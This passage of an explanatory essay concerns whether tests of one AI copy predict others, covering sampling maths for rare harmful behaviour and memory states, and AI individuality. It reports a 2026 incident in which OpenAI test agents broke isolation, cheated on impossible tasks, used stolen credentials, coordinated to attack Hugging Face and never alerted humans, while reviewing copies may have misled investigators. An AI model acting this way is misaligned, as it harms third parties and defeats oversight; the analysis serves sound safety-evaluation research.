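After 100 tests the error is 37 + 0.63, and more testing cannot bring it below 37. Copies with the same context have no variance between individuals (V_I). If their total variance is also 100, all of it is variance within individuals (V_W), and 100 tests reduce the error to 1.

| | 100 tests of one individual | One test each of 100 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an R of 0.37 | 37.6 | 1.0 |
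| Copies with the same context | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A tester can study a model by running many trials on one copy, whereas a biologist has to test many genetically identical fish. Copies have no equivalent of the developmental noise that makes one fly a poor guide to the next, and testers can reset a copy so that earlier trials don't affect later ones. Different laboratories can also pool their results, because they are all testing the same weights.

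Rare behaviour is still hard to find. If a fresh copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving some harmful response, 3,000 trials have only a 3 per cent chance of revealing it. With ten million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They study the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, which can be tiny but above zero. The largest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so a small test can help forecast the results of a much larger one. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. But the forecasts extend a trend among the test queries, so if none of those queries comes with months of notes, the trend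 may not hold for copies that have such notes.

### Memories that did not exist during the test

Copies that keep notes are the best reason to doubt that one copy's test results apply to the others, because their memories form after testing ends. Alisch and colleagues swapped memories and showed that they can affect behaviour as much as a persona prompt does.

Testers can look for dangerous memories by sampling them. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the memory states that copies reach in use leads to a bad action. A tester who examines one state at random has a 0.999 chance of missing the problem. With n independent draws, the chance of missing it every time is 0.999ⁿ. To bring that down to 5 per cent, the tester needs:

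n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

| Independent memory states tested | Chance of seeing at least one bad action |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

If a tester makes 3,000 draws and finds no copy in a dangerous state, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. With a million users who each have their own notes, a rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 1,000 copies in a dangerous state.

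A dangerous memory may not lead to a bad action every time. If it does so in one trial out of ten, the tester needs about 30,000 memory states with one trial each. If the tester instead saves each state and runs it 22 times, a dangerous state has a 90 per cent chance of producing a bad action at least once, and about 3,300 states are enough. This takes more trials in total, but a realistic memory might take weeks to build, while a rerun might take only minutes.

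These figures apply only if the tester samples from the memories that copies really form. Tests that all start from a blank memory may never show the problem. In the toy model of notes and habits, for example, a copy might do something harmful only if it has picked habit A in all of its first 100 choices. One copy in 101 will reach that state. If every test starts from the original two notes and stops after ten choices, the chance of seeing the harm is zero, however many tests are run. If the tests run for all 100 choices, about 300 of them give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

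Long simulated histories are therefore much better than short tests from a blank memory, but they have to be realistic. We know how notes build up in the toy model. With real copies, testers have to guess what users, documents and other agents will contribute, and if they guess wrong, even 3,000 draws can miss a state that is common in actual use. Some users will also try to produce bad behaviour on purpose, and random draws may not represent the states they find.

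Testing copies with blank memories is more informative when the product starts every conversation afresh, because the copies in use then differ from the tested ones mainly in what users type, and testers can collect many examples of that. For an assistant that keeps notes for a year, the same test mostly shows how it behaves on its first day, before it has built up any notes.

### What counts as one individual

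So far, "individual" has meant a set of notes and the copies that use it. Kulveit (2025) argues in *The Pando Problem* that AI safety researchers often assume a human kind of individuality without noticing. He compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. Each tree seems to be an individual, because cutting one down leaves the others standing, but the grove is also one organism, and neither view is right for every purpose.

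Kulveit lists several things that could count as the individual in AI, and the table gives the main ones. The last column, which applies the argument about inputs, is not from his essay.

| Individual | What holds it together | How far a test result carries |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation | One context | To reruns of the same conversation |
| A model | One set of weights | To every copy, for similar inputs |
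| A model family | A name and a fairly steady character across updates | To later versions, if the updates left the behaviour alone |
| A character | A personality that different models could be trained to have | To other models with that character, but only as a guess |

He thinks human assumptions lead to two opposite mistakes. People may expect too much consistency from a model. Its behaviour depends heavily on context, so, he says, its response to an artificial-sounding ethical dilemma may not reveal much. People may also overlook how easily similar AIs could cooperate. One copy's prediction of what another will do is also evidence about what the first will do, so the two might act together without communicating.

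One objection was that the essay is largely a rehash of *Simulators*, an earlier essay about language models, which a reply flatly denied. A reader raised a more useful objection about products in which several copies, sometimes of different models, leave notes and instructions for later ones. The reader argued that these products don't fit any of Kulveit's categories and look more like an organisation. The copies can also coordinate openly, whereas much of the essay is about coordination without communication. For testing, this is probably the most important missing case, because the notes and the links between copies affect behaviour and a test of a single copy includes neither.

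*The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that a model can treat its weights, its persona or a single conversation as itself. It reports experiments showing that changing which of these a model identifies with can alter its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. It also finds that models tend to prefer coherent identities. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, however, extends those experiments and reports that models given a self-contradictory identity in their instructions sometimes preferred to keep it when offered a coherent one, although the effect was weaker in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

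*The Artificial Self* claims that copies should be unusually good at coordinating. One reader objected that this was true mainly of groups designed to work together. A shopper's agent and a shop's sales agents, for example, would have little reason to share what they know.

Testers don't need to decide which of these is the true individual. If a sentence about identity changes what a model does, that sentence is another input to vary. The choice of individual matters more when we count evidence, because a thousand copies that read the same notes may amount to a single observation.

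### The July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

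About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. Sol agents seem to have been less likely to join. OpenAI's search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 copies of the research model and 122 of Sol. If 5 per cent of the 700 attackers were Sol, about 35 of the 122 Sol agents took part (29 per cent), compared with about 665 of the 1,074 copies of the research model (62 per cent). These figures are rough, and the gap may only mean that a smaller share of the Sol agents was still running when the attack began.

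Circumstances seem to explain most of the other differences. The agents that found the board were usually ones that OpenAI had accidentally given an impossible task. They looked for ways to cheat and came across each other. Whether they then joined the attack depended largely on whether they were there at the time. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90 per cent quickly joined. The overall figure of 700 out of 1,200 therefore makes the agents look more divided than they were.

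METR describes one agent that refused outright because it judged the activity malicious. It may have had different information from the other agents, or an unlikely word early in its reasoning may have led it to refuse. To find out, researchers would have to restore the agent to the moment before it refused and run it again many times. The cause would be in its context if it refused in nearly every run, and chance if it usually joined in.

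Single decisions were a poor guide to an agent's other behaviour. One agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). The same agent had found the stolen credentials and the method that started the attack, as a commenter pointed out on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

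The agents also took on different roles, but again their circumstances differed. The agent that started the main board had little of its computing budget left. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the second went on to coordinate the work of hundreds of others. Agents that volunteered for risky experiments were often near the end of their budgets, or believed they had already ruined their chance of passing.

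Some of the evidence supports generalising from one copy to others. Agents were exchanging messages in June. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the software they used to do this, which erased everything they had written. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day new agents were also leaving each other messages. The agent that started the main message board didn't know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. The habit evidently didn't depend on old messages, and someone who had studied the June agents could have predicted it in July. However, METR saw only one transcript from before the messages were erased, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

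Copies were also alike in what they failed to do. METR had an AI model search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on. The model found between three and six, and none of them alerted a human.

The attack itself is poor evidence about how copies diverge on their own, because the 700 agents influenced each other and did not decide independently. They read the same board, exchanged files and gave each other instructions, so they shared part of their context. Participation rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent after one agent showed that a method worked. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

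Contact between copies also undermines the sampling calculation. Suppose a tester examines 3,000 copies in 30 groups, and the copies in each group share one set of notes. If 1 in 1,000 sets of notes is dangerous, the tester has made only 30 independent draws, and the chance of seeing a bad action is 3 per cent. It would be 95 per cent if all 3,000 copies were independent.

The high rate of participation has two possible explanations. Each agent might have attacked Hugging Face by itself if it had discovered the method, because the same weights in the same situation tend to produce the same behaviour. Or most of them might have joined only because others had. In METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were labelled as wanting information about how the test was scored, 25 as following an assignment from another agent and 21 as wanting to help their peers, with many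 in more than one category. This doesn't settle the question, because even an agent that wanted the scoring information for itself had usually learned from the board where to look. An AI model assigned the labels, and METR did not have time to check them closely.

One OpenAI researcher said the company had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's instructions so readily. If so, the critic of *The Artificial Self* may be right that coordination comes mostly from design, but the training also affected agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart.

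Researchers could test the two explanations by restoring agents to the point just before they joined, showing some of them the real board and others a board with the same technical information but no sign of other participants, and comparing how many attacked. METR couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access either. Commenters on LessWrong criticised this restriction and the narrow scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only a limited period, while its own report covers what happened before and after.

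The investigators also relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although Sol had taken part in the attack. METR found that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and could not rule out that the copies had misled the investigators. Every copy of a model starts with any blind spots the model has, so adding more copies as reviewers won't necessarily reveal what the first one missed.
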